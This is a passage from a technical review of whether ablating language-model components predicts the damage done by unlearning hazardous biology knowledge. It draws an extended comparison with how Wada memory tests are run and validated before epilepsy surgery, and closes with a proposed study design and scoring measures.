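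In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of MLP units. Setting those units to zero raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general text. The team then trained the model briefly on general text, and then on two biology examples. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on general text. Judging by the ablation alone, removing these units would have seemed to harm mainly general ability, but brief training repaired most of that harm.

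Routing also affected unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights help to predict one part of a subject, they also help with the rest, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology, and treated the articles in three ways:

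| Articles | Reserved weights during the run | Weights that training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| A random tenth of the rest | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Everything else | On | All weights |

The second group of articles trains the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the team set those weights to zero permanently. (LACUNA used similar masking to plant personal details.)

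### What zeroing removed and what it cost

Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99 percent means that the model does no better than an ordinary one trained with 1 percent of the computation. They compared zeroing with data filtering, in which the model never sees the unwanted articles:

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
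|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then zeroing | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and the related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the same amount of computation. Some damage to related subjects is unavoidable, since medicine depends partly on biology, but masking caused much more damage than leaving out the biology articles.

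Zeroing caused only part of the biology deficit. The model already had an 85 percent penalty in biology before zeroing, because biology text had been able to change so few weights. An ablation score would miss this earlier deficit. A looser version reserved more units and let biology text change some shared weights as well. Its biology penalty rose from 30 percent before zeroing to 88 percent afterwards, so zeroing caused most of its deficit.

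The lost biology knowledge was hard to restore. The team trained the models further on an equal mix of biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model's biology loss. This took 350 steps after masking and zeroing, and 325 or 350 steps for the two filtered models. After RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, it took only 50. The zeroed model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, which might have slowed its relearning. The team also compared it with a model trained without biology articles, whose training they stopped early so that the two matched on general knowledge. The zeroed model still relearned about as slowly, but its biology loss fell faster in the first steps, so some of the knowledge was probably only hidden.

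### Deleting the reserved part and training again

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models after their initial training. Each layer of these models contains many small MLPs, known as experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team added eight experts to every layer and trained the model to use them for hazardous biology or cybersecurity. Test scores with the new experts blocked during a run were within half a percentage point of the scores after they were deleted. In one of the models, deleting the same number of original experts at random hardly changed the biology score.

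Ablation therefore forecast the immediate effect of deletion almost perfectly, as expected. The results after further training are more informative. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25 percent:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deleting the new experts | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
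| After also applying RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

In the first two models, fine-tuning on text without life sciences returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU's effect but not the loss from deletion. Jin and colleagues do not report fine-tuning a model after deletion without RMU, which would be needed to confirm this. In Gemma 4, part of RMU's effect also remained after fine-tuning.

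In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four specialist subjects its own module in models with up to 5 billion weights. Switching a module off left the model about as poor at that subject as if it had never been trained on the specialist text, even after a small amount of retraining. Turning the module's strength up from zero to one restored the ability and left general performance unchanged. But Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps substantially with a useful one.

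### Six models with graded separation

Most developers who want to unlearn something have a model that wasn't trained this way. They need to know whether the way it stores a subject will make removing that subject damage the model's other abilities. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used masking to study this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of 254 million weights each on Wikipedia, following Shilov's design, but masked only during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model instead of zeroing the reserved weights, and gave the methods no information about how the models had been trained.

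Before unlearning, they measured how separately each model represented biology and other subjects. They took 1,024 passages from each group and averaged the final layer's activations over each passage, which turns a passage into a single point. They then compared the two clouds of points. One of their measures comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*:

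entanglement = (spread within the forget set + spread within the retain set) ÷ (average squared distance of the two sets' centres from the overall centre)

Suppose two equally large sets each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 2 apart. Each centre is then 1 from the overall centre, and the score is 2/1 = 2. If the centres are 4 apart, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. A lower score means better separation.

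The other two measures increase with separation. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two clouds after a transformation that also captures differences in their shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud must move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

Biology moved further from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent masking. As a control, the team compared general articles with articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, two groups that masking should not have separated. They also moved apart, but three to four times less. Absorption may explain this, because the related articles contain biology that nobody labelled.

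The team then compared the models at equal forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in biology loss. The table shows how much more the unmasked model's loss rose on other text than that of the most separated models, those with at least 60 percent masking:

| Method | How it works | General text | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Makes biology text less likely and trains on the retain set | About 4 times | About 4 times |
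| WDR | Trains on the retain set and pushes all weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times | Same direction, small difference |
| RMU | Scrambles the activations for biology text | About 4 times | No clear order |

The WDR results are weak because the models' standard errors overlap. With RMU, the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated ones, although the measures placed it among the entangled models. RMU also did only about a hundredth as much damage to general text as WDR in every model, so the fourfold difference under RMU is between two very small losses.

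Related subjects were the hardest to protect, partly because the unlearning methods never trained on them. Two other papers report a similar pattern within single models. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that several methods harm examples close to the forget set, even though retraining without that set would have preserved them. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes examples strongly correlated with the forget set as particularly vulnerable.

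### How close this comes to a clinical validation study

Wybitul and colleagues measured a property of each model, then unlearned biology in every model and compared the property with the collateral damage. Epilepsy researchers similarly compare Wada scores with memory after surgery. Including even the least promising models avoids the verification bias in the amnesia studies. The team also set the degree of separation themselves, whereas clinicians can only observe how damaged a patient's hippocampus is.

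Earlier evidence came from varying the data. Zhao and colleagues chose sets of 3,000 images that differed in how entangled they were with the rest of an image classifier's training data, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the more entangled sets. But some images may be harder to forget for other reasons. Wybitul and colleagues kept the forget set the same and changed the model.

In the planting experiments, giving a method the location of the knowledge produced no visible advantage. Here, separation helped even though no method was given the location. How much a subject shares with the rest of the model may therefore matter more than whether the researcher knows where it is.

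However, the masking may have changed more than separation, as the team acknowledges. Shilov's fully masked model had learned biology poorly before any removal, so the most separated of the six models probably had too. Weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove wherever it is stored. Measuring each model against its own starting loss corrects for different starting points, but not for how firmly the model had learned the subject. A useful control would be an unmasked model that knows equally little biology because it was trained on fewer biology articles. If unlearning does as much collateral damage to that model as to the ordinary one, weak learning cannot explain the result.

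The evidence also covers only one model design, one model size and one subject. The team trained one model at each level of masking and repeated only the unlearning, five times per setting, so the standard errors leave out variation between training runs. The six models form two clusters, which makes it hard to tell whether damage decreases steadily as separation increases. Nobody trained the models further after unlearning to test whether separation makes the loss last.

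### What an ablation score could add

Two subjects could be far apart in a model's final-layer representations and still rely on the same components in earlier layers, where RMU makes its changes. Separation in the final layer therefore doesn't show which weights produce those representations, or how much the model's other abilities depend on those weights. An ablation tests that dependence directly.

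Other measures taken inside the network come closer to this. *CLUE* (2025) counts the neurons that matter for both the forget set and the retain set. For hazardous cybersecurity and four ordinary language tasks, it classed 32 to 44 percent of neurons as shared before unlearning. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores individual examples by the components a model uses for them, and reports that the score distinguishes examples that are easy to unlearn from hard ones. Neither measure has yet been tested across models in which the degree of separation is controlled.

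The six Wikipedia models would allow one at little cost, because their reserved weights are intact and the outcomes of unlearning are already known. Researchers would zero the reserved weights in a copy of each original model and calculate

collateral forecast = rise in loss on other text ÷ rise in loss on biology

Suppose zeroing the reserved weights raises the loss by 0.02 on other text and 0.50 on biology in a well-separated model, and by 0.03 on both in the unmasked one. The forecast, which is the rise on other text divided by the rise on biology, would be 0.04 for the first model and 1 for the second. Zeroing the same number of random weights would show how much of each rise to expect from any ablation of that size. For RMU, the researchers should also ablate the MLPs in the three layers it changes, because a forecast from the reserved weights may miss damage done there.

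Researchers could then check whether the forecast matches the damage each method did, and whether it predicts that damage better than the separation measures do. The second check is harder because masking should improve both the separation and the forecast, and six models are too few to distinguish two predictors that rise and fall together. If an ablation score correctly predicted that RMU would do little damage to the model with 20 percent masking, it would capture information that the separation measures missed, though a match on one model could be luck.

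Comparing subjects within each model could provide more evidence. If zeroing the reserved weights hurts medicine more than chemistry, unlearning biology should also hurt medicine more. Researchers could make such predictions for every Wikipedia topic and check them against the loss on each topic after unlearning, while accounting for the dependence between topics in the same model.

The reserved weights could also help show whether unlearning removed the model's knowledge of biology or hid it. After unlearning, the researchers would copy the model, zero the reserved weights in one copy, and train both copies on a small amount of biology. If the copy with intact reserved weights relearned much faster, those weights probably still held usable knowledge after unlearning.

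## How test procedures differ between hospitals and between AI studies

A cut-off that one hospital has validated is useful to another only if both run the test in much the same way. Epilepsy centres have no standard procedure for the Wada test. Researchers who ablate networks have even more choices, any of which can change how important a component seems.

### Two memory tests compared

The teams in Augusta, at the Medical College of Georgia, and at the Cleveland Clinic disagreed about how well Wada memory scores predict verbal memory decline. They had also given their patients different tests, which Loring and colleagues and Lineweaver and colleagues describe:

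| | Augusta | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 75 to 125 mg of amobarbital | 100 or 125 mg of amobarbital, then methohexital from March 2001 |
| First injection | Left and right in turn, from patient to patient | Usually the side due for surgery |
| Items to remember | Eight real objects | Up to 16 cards with words, line drawings or abstract designs |
| Memory test | Yes or no to each of the eight objects and 16 new ones | Pick each item from a choice of four |
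| Score | Objects recognised minus half the false alarms | Percentage correct |
| Average score from guessing | 0 | 25 percent |

A patient in Augusta who says yes to everything recognises all eight objects but also makes 16 false alarms, so the score is 8 − 16/2 = 0. In Cleveland, a patient who remembers nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right. If a patient remembers a share *r* of the items and guesses the rest, then

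expected Cleveland score = *r* + (1 − *r*)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75*r*

A patient who remembers 40 percent of the items would score about 55 percent in Cleveland. In Augusta the same patient would score about 40 percent, provided they said no to everything unfamiliar. If both hospitals set the pass mark at 50 percent, the patient would pass in Cleveland and fail in Augusta. In Cleveland, guessing also shrinks the difference between the two sides by a quarter, so a true difference of 40 points would appear as 30.

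The order of the injections can also affect the scores, because the second score will be too low if some of the first dose is still acting during the second test. Augusta alternated the order so that this error would fall equally on both sides. In Cleveland the second injection was usually on the side opposite the planned surgery. Doctors already expect a low score after that injection, so any leftover drug would have exaggerated the difference between the two sides.

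Cleveland's procedure also changed during the study. When amobarbital ran short, the team gave the last ten of its 87 patients methohexital, 3 mg followed by 2 mg half a minute later. It also dropped the abstract designs, which cut the maximum from 16 items to 12, and analysed the scores from both versions together as percentages.

Percentages adjust for the number of items but not for their difficulty. Suppose a patient recognises three of the four designs and half of the other 12 items. The same memory performance would score 56 percent (9 out of 16) on the old version and 50 percent (6 out of 12) on the new one. The designs were the hardest items to put into words, so dropping them could matter most after a left injection, when many patients lose language. The change affected only ten patients, so it probably had little influence on Cleveland's overall result.

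Methohexital and amobarbital seem to act similarly. *Sodium Methohexital (Brevital) as an Anesthetic in the Wada Test* (2002) reports much the same behavioural and neurological effects with both, based on 86 patients. But methohexital wears off so quickly that doctors inject it twice on each side.

### Dose, objects and timing

Higher doses of amobarbital are associated with lower memory scores on the Wada test. In *Amobarbital dose effects on Wada memory testing*, Loring, Meador and Lee (1992) studied 72 patients who later had temporal lobe surgery. The more amobarbital these patients received on the side of their seizures, the less they recognised afterwards (r = −0.40). Those who received more than 125 mg did significantly worse than the others.

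Dose accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Other differences between the patients may explain part of this, since the abstract does not suggest that the doctors set the doses at random. The Augusta team nevertheless excluded patients from its study of memory decline if they had received more than 125 mg. Early results are even harder to compare with modern ones. According to Loring and Meador, Wada gave his first 15 patients 250 mg on each side, and doctors in Montreal were using 200 mg in 1964.

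The choice of items also matters. Real objects are more awkward to handle than pictures, so Loring, Hermann and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Wada Memory Stimulus Type in Discriminating Lateralized Temporal Lobe Impairment*, tested whether line drawings would do as well. After each injection, 96 patients at four centres saw four objects, then four drawings, then four more objects. All of them had language on the left and later had surgery on one temporal lobe. The team then checked whether the scores pointed to the correct side, counting only differences of at least 25 percentage points:

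| | Correct side | No clear difference | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 58 | 31 | 7 |
| Line drawings | 54 | 23 | 19 |

Nearly all the extra errors occurred in the 47 patients who had surgery on the left. Drawings indicated the wrong side in 16 of them, and objects did so in five.

These counts probably exaggerate the advantage of objects, because chance will produce more wrong answers with the drawings. With only four drawings, recognising one more after one injection than after the other makes a 25-point difference, while with eight objects the same difference requires recognising two more.

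The number of items can't explain everything, though. The Augusta team scored the first four objects separately. After a left injection, patients with left-sided seizures recognised 63 percent of those objects but only 29 percent of the four drawings, even though they saw the objects first, when the drug was strongest.

According to Loring and colleagues, the scores also indicate the side of the seizures more clearly when patients see the objects about 50 seconds after the injection than when they see them after four and a half minutes, when the drug is wearing off.

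### Surveys of practice

Williamson, Tatum and Loring (2002), in *WADA WE DOING WITH WADA*, surveyed 21 North American centres. The average first dose was 112 mg, with a standard deviation of 13 mg, about what an even split between centres using 100 mg and 125 mg would produce. Doses varied less than in earlier surveys, but other parts of the procedure still differed. Before starting the memory test, 62 percent of centres waited for both paralysis and slowed brain waves, 20 percent relied on one of these signs, and the rest used another criterion. The time between the two injections averaged 34.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes.

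Practice in Europe seemed more uniform. *The Wada test in Austrian, Dutch, German, and Swiss epilepsy centers* (2008) covers 1,421 procedures at 16 centres between 2000 and 2005. The centres followed similar protocols even though they had no common standard. Their clinicians trusted the test for language but doubted its reliability and validity for memory.

In the same year, a survey by Baxendale and colleagues showed that centres were moving away from giving the Wada test to every candidate for surgery. Only 44 percent of the centres they approached replied, so the actual shift may have been larger or smaller. In a commentary on the survey, Helmstaedter (2008) argued that a formal trial of the test would first need a standard procedure and agreed pass marks. The trial would also have to allow for differences between patients and between operations, since surgeons no longer all removed the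 same part of the lobe.

Hospitals still don't seem to share a standard Wada procedure. *Indications and expectations for neuropsychological assessment* (2019) gives a checklist of good practice for psychological testing in epilepsy care. But a more recent tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anaesthesiologists' societies, describes Wada tests whose drug, dose, injection speed, memory items and scoring vary between centres.

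Because amobarbital is in short supply, some centres now use propofol or etomidate instead. *Experience of adverse events with cerebral propofol testing in patients* describes 240 injections in Warsaw. The usual dose was 10 mg, but in 36 cases doctors gave 3 to 5 mg more because the first dose had caused little or no paralysis. Adjusting the dose this way may make the effect more consistent between patients.

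### Pass marks and pooled results

Some hospitals base the pass mark on how many items the patient recognises, and others on the difference between the two sides, so the same patient can pass at one hospital and fail at another. For example, a patient might recognise three of eight objects after the injection on the side due for surgery and none after the other injection. This patient would fail at a hospital that requires four objects but pass at one that requires a difference of at least two and a half in the expected direction. A patient who recognises five objects both times would pass at the first hospital and fail at the second.

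Definitions can change a result even when the test and the patients stay the same. Loring and Meador report that the Georgia team classed 17 of 91 right-handed patients as having language in both hemispheres when it counted any clear sign of language on both sides, but only four when it looked instead for a dominant side. In a survey from the late 1980s, centres classed between 0 and 60 percent of their patients as having language on both sides. Some of that range must reflect different patients, but different definitions could produce much of it.

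Combining results from several hospitals can also create a false association. In this invented example, hospital A uses a high dose, so many patients fail, and its surgeons remove more tissue, so many patients decline:

| | Declined after failing | Declined after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Both together | 13 of 40 (33%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

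The test does not predict decline at either hospital, but when the results are combined, patients who fail seem much more likely to decline. Different procedures can also hide a real association, because the same score means good memory at one hospital and poor memory at another. Researchers can avoid the false association by comparing patients within each hospital before combining the results. To avoid hiding a real one, they also need to put the scores on a common scale.

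### Choices that change an ablation score

The nearest counterpart of the drug and its dose is the value that replaces a component's activity. Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the score of the right answer. Its activation is 6 on the sentence under test, 5 on average over ordinary text, and 3 on some other sentence:

| Replacement | New activation | Fall in the answer's score |
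|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Average over ordinary text | 5 | 1 |
| Value from the other sentence | 3 | 3 |

The component looks six times as important with zeroing as with averaging, and neither figure is wrong, because the two methods remove different things. Zeroing removes everything the component adds, including what it adds to every sentence. Averaging keeps that common part and removes only what the component adds to this particular sentence.

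The better replacement for a component's output depends on the removal being forecast. Replacing the output with zero has the same effect as deleting the component's output weights. Replacing it with its average may be a closer match if unlearning will weaken the component's response to the forget set and leave the rest unchanged. In a real network, either replacement may also disrupt later layers, as Li and Janson warned.

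The unit ablated matters because even a single attention head is a larger share of some models than of others. One head is 0.7 percent of the 144 in BERT but 0.1 percent of the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. Researchers also cannot work out the effect of a large ablation by adding up the effects of small ones, because some components may take over the function of those removed, as heads in GPT-2 did.

The layer where a fact appears to be located can depend on how the fact is worded. Benz and colleagues used three phrasings about the Eiffel Tower and got a different layer for each. A study that used only one phrasing would not have shown how uncertain its result was.

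The measure of damage can also make the same ablation look large or small. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one scores *d* points more than the wrong one. The probability of the right answer, counting only these two, is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

In Gong and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, ablating the three main heads reduced the average gap from 2.57 to 2.29, a fall of 11 percent. At those gaps, P falls only from 92.9 to 90.8 percent, and the right answer is still the more likely one, so accuracy does not change. An ablation that lowers the gap by 2 points would reduce P only from 99.8 to 98.2 percent in a model that starts at 6, but in a model that starts at 1 it would reduce P from 73 to 27 percent and reverse the answer. Comparing models by accuracy alone would therefore partly measure how large each model's gap was before the ablation.

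These choices also affect claims about circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. To check a circuit, researchers keep it running, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the resulting scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. It concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit itself. Scores for two circuits are therefore comparable only if researchers ablated the rest of the model in the same way.

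### A shared test for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares localisation methods on four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits. It uses this measure:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

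A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly has a faithfulness of 1, or 100 percent, but a circuit can score higher by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the answer and another subtracts 3, so the intact model scores 7. If the model scores 0 with everything ablated, a circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 10/7, or 143 percent. This circuit is a poor description of the model even though it performs the task better.

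MIB therefore has two summary scores, one that rewards high performance and one that measures the distance from 100 percent. Both are calculated over a range of circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just because researchers picked a size that suits it. Attribution methods and methods that learn a whole group of components at once did best. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' experiments, in which learning a group worked better than ranking neurons one by one.

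A shared procedure lets researchers compare methods, but the results may still predict unlearning poorly. MIB measures what a circuit can do while the rest of the model is off, which is closer to the Wada injection opposite the planned surgery than to the one on the same side. Nobody removes the circuit permanently and tests the model again. Similarly, if every hospital adopted Augusta's protocol, they would still have to compare its scores with patients' memory after surgery.

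### A shared test for unlearning

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) standardised much of the testing done after unlearning. The software combines many unlearning methods and 16 measures of success with three established benchmarks, which cover invented authors, news and books, and hazardous knowledge. Researchers can run different methods on the same data with the same scoring code, so results no longer differ just because two teams wrote their own versions of a test.

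The project also tests the measures themselves. A good measure should distinguish models that learned the target information from models that never saw it. Its result should also stay similar after someone trains the unlearned model a little further or rounds its weights to save memory. These checks matter for validating ablation because a faulty outcome measure can make a correct forecast look wrong. The team released more than 450 trained models, which others can use to check new measures.

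*OpenUnlearning* does not settle when to stop unlearning. Suppose that after 100 steps, one method has lowered accuracy to 40 percent on the forget set and 95 percent on the retain set. After 300 steps, the figures are 10 and 80 percent. A second method reaches 25 and 90 percent. If researchers stop the first method at 100 steps, it forgets less than the second but retains more, and the reverse is true at 300 steps. Wybitul and colleagues therefore compared models at equal forgetting, while Lee and colleagues plotted the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention.

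Common scoring code also doesn't set how much further training a model should undergo before the final measurement. The software compares unlearning methods and measures, not forecasts, so researchers who want to validate ablation as a predictor have to add the ablation test themselves and record its result before unlearning begins.

### What to report

Researchers can repeat an ablation, so they can try several replacement values and dozens of phrasings. A useful repeat uses new prompts on the same subject and, if possible, a separately trained copy of the model. Rerunning the same code on the same prompts with zero as the replacement adds little, because the answer should be practically the same every time. If the ranking of components changes with each useful repeat, it is unlikely to predict what unlearning will do.

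The table lists the details a report must include before anyone can compare its results with those from another model. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in epilepsy surgery, though some matches are loose.

| Item | What to state | Nearest clinical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons, attention heads, layers or single weights, and how the researchers chose them | Artery injected |
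| Share of the model | Number of units ablated and the percentage of all such units | Amount of brain silenced |
| Replacement value | Zero, average or another input's value, and the text that supplied it | Drug and dose |
| Prompts | Number, wording and source, and whether any also appear in the forget set | Objects, drawings or words shown |
| Score | Exact formula, value before ablation, and any correction for guessing | Scoring rule and pass mark |
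| Repeat reliability | Agreement between repeats with new prompts and, if possible, new copies of the model | Agreement between two tests on the same side |
| Unlearning method | Training objective, data, settings and which weights could change | Type of operation |
| Stopping point | Number of steps, or the level of forgetting at which training stopped, and who chose it and when | Amount of tissue removed |
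| Follow-up | Amount and kind of later training, and every point at which the researchers measured the model | Time between surgery and the memory test |

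## How to test whether ablation predicts loss after unlearning

A direct test would ablate parts of many models, record the damage, unlearn the same targets, and check whether the ablation results had predicted the losses. A search of recent preprints found no such study, although one may exist elsewhere. The design described here is a proposal that borrows from the closest studies and is meant to avoid their weaknesses.

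### The nearest existing studies

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* scores examples for difficulty before unlearning them. It first finds the examples that are easiest and hardest to unlearn, then maps the circuit that the original model uses for each group. Any other example gets the score

difficulty = distance from the easy circuit ÷ (distance from the easy circuit + distance from the hard circuit)

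where distance is 1 minus similarity. An example whose circuit is 0.8 similar to the easy one and 0.4 similar to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. The researchers used these scores to assemble new forget sets. Unlearning reached an average effectiveness of 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set, compared with 57.8 on the standard one.

This forecast isn't fully independent of the outcome, because the reference examples come from unlearning runs on the same data. If some of those examples were also in the new sets, the test partly repeated a result the researchers already had. The reference circuits also come from the model under study, so it's unclear whether a forecast would hold for other models.

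*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removed abilities from several families of models by pruning them in 50 steps. In the largest OPT model, pruning that reduced coding performance by about 80 percent also reduced performance on general text by about 20 percent. Because the pruning was both the ablation and the removal, there was no separate outcome to predict.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in known weights of a 7-billion-weight model. Their localisation score identified those weights almost perfectly (0.981, where chance is 0.5). But the place where a fact was stored was also the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 targets. Always choosing LoRA, a small set of extra weights that researchers train alongside the original ones, would have been right for 35.

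One option nearly always won in this experiment, so there was little for a locator to predict. ROME's near-perfect edits caused the same problem. A study of ablation needs some targets that the model loses and some that it largely keeps. Researchers could adjust the strength of unlearning on a few practice targets until both outcomes occur, then leave those targets out of the analysis.

### Forecast first, then unlearn everything

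Before unlearning a target, the researchers ablate the chosen component and measure how far performance falls on the target and on the abilities the model should keep. They use the first drop to forecast target loss and the second to forecast collateral damage. They also settle the analysis beforehand, along with the details in the reporting table, such as the replacement value and the prompts.

Writing all this down first matters because a choice made after seeing the results can change the conclusion. Loring and colleagues chose their cut-off for memory decline from the same 17 patients on whom they tested it. Qian and colleagues used the gradient difference method to compare their own way of choosing weights with a rival on four kinds of planted personal detail. Their method scored 7.1 points worse on a measure that combines forgetting and collateral damage. When they left out birth cities,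 a choice they made after seeing the results, it scored 0.01 points better. A rerun with new random seeds put it 0.86 points behind. They report the result on all four kinds of detail as their main one.

Next, the researchers unlearn every target, each in a fresh copy of the model, whatever the ablation predicted. This removes the verification bias that makes the amnesia studies hard to interpret. Surgeons can't remove it this way because they can't operate on a copy of the patient. The researchers should include targets with middling ablation scores, because studying only the highest and lowest scores would exaggerate the correlation.

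Researchers should test more than one unlearning method and analyse each separately, because an ablation score might predict the results of one method but not another. Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of weights for two related methods, NPO and SimNPO, based on the predicted effect of each method's updates. The reported overlap implies that only about a quarter of the weights in each set were also in the other.

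### Three kinds of run

Each forecast needs three kinds of run to test it:

| Run | Training | Weights that can change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed | Unlearn the target | The ablated component | Loss when unlearning follows the localisation |
| Random region | Unlearn the target | Equally many weights elsewhere | Loss that does not depend on that location |
| Neutral | Continue on unrelated text | Equally many weights chosen at random | Change caused by further training alone |

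The random region should contain the same mix of attention and MLP weights as the component, as it did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They made a model unlearn hazardous biology and, separately, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The table shows the percentage of questions on the unlearned task that the model then got wrong:

| Weights that could change | Biology | Repeated patterns |
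|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 87.3 |
| Random components | 71.6 | 95.2 |
| Located components | 73.6 | 95.5 |

Located components improved forgetting by 5.1 points in biology and 8.2 in pattern copying, but random components (the middle row) account for 3.1 and 7.9 of those points. Without that row, the whole improvement would seem to come from localisation. Accuracy on a separate task that the model should keep was also slightly higher with located components than with random ones, by 1.6 points in biology and 0.8 in pattern copying.

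This is a problem for claims based only on comparing localised methods with ordinary fine-tuning. *CLUE* reports that localised methods kept more of the model's other abilities and attributes this to finding the important neurons, but changing fewer weights could produce some of the same benefit. In Qian and colleagues' tests on facts about invented authors, the reported margins imply that random selection did better than the same seven of nine other ways of choosing weights, including one based on activation patching, with both unlearning methods. Some of the differences were small.

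The ablation forecast needs a random control too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1 percent of units most responsive to each of several grammatical rules, then replaced their activity with an average value. Performance fell by 7.88 percent on average, compared with 5.82 percent when the researchers did the same to random units. About three quarters of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred without localisation. Researchers should repeat both the random ablations and the random-region unlearning several times, because a single random choice may give an unusual result.

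### Scoring a loss against control runs

The neutral runs show how much a score changes when nobody is trying to remove the target. They correspond to the unoperated patients behind regression-based norms. The score for a loss is

loss score = (accuracy after unlearning − average accuracy after neutral runs) ÷ standard deviation of the neutral runs

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions about a target correctly at first. After the neutral runs, it answers 62 percent correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If unlearning lowers accuracy to 40 percent, the score is (40 − 62)/5 = −4.4, far outside the ordinary range. If accuracy falls only to 58 percent, the score is −0.8, which is within the ordinary range even though the model has lost 12 points since the start.

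The random-region runs are scored the same way. If they lower accuracy to 45 percent, their score is −3.4. Accuracy is then 22 points below the neutral average in the aimed run and 17 points below it in the random-region runs, so only 5 points of the drop depend on aiming at the ablated component.

The number of neutral runs matters because the average and standard deviation are estimated from those runs. With *n* runs, the usual correction multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/*n*) and sets a wider limit for small *n*. With ten runs, a fall to 40 percent scores −4.2, well beyond the two-sided 5 percent limit of −2.3. With three runs, the same fall scores −3.8 and the limit is −4.3, so it would not count as clearly outside the ordinary range.

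Researchers can score collateral damage in the same way, separately for each ability they want to keep. They should also report the changes in percentage points, because in a model whose neutral runs barely differ, a fall of two points could get an extreme score and still have no practical importance.

### Equal retention, MU95 and AUES

To keep the stopping point from deciding the comparison, Lee and colleagues used two measures, both based on blends of the original and the unlearned model:

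blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They raised α from 0 (no unlearning) to 1 (the full amount) in steps of 0.05.

MU95 is a model's forget quality at the point where its general usefulness has fallen to 95 percent of its original value. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the model's answers with those of a model trained without the forget set. Values closer to zero are better because there is less evidence of a difference between the two models. Llama's forget quality before unlearning was −20.37. As an example of how MU95 is calculated, suppose usefulness starts at 0.60, which makes the target 0.57. If one blend has a usefulness of 0.58 and a forget quality of −14, and the next has 0.56 and −12, the target lies halfway between them, so MU95 is −13.

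The area scores in their experiments with true and random vectors measure the area under the extraction strength curve (AUES). The curve plots forgetting (1 minus extraction strength on the forget set) and retention (extraction strength on the retain set) for every blend. Suppose retention is 1.0 when forgetting is 0, 0.8 when forgetting is 0.5, and 0.2 when forgetting is 1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A method with the same end points but a retention of 0.5 in the middle has an area of 0.55.

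The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In Llama, random vectors and those selected by WAGLE had almost the same AUES, 0.529 and 0.525, but their MU95 values were −14.87 and −16.61. AUES includes results from heavily damaged models that nobody would use, while MU95 is taken at a level of damage that a developer might accept. An adapted MU95 is therefore the better main measure for this study. It would be the loss score for the target at the blend that keeps 95 percent of general usefulness. If a run never reduces usefulness that far, the researchers can use the fully unlearned model and report that they did.

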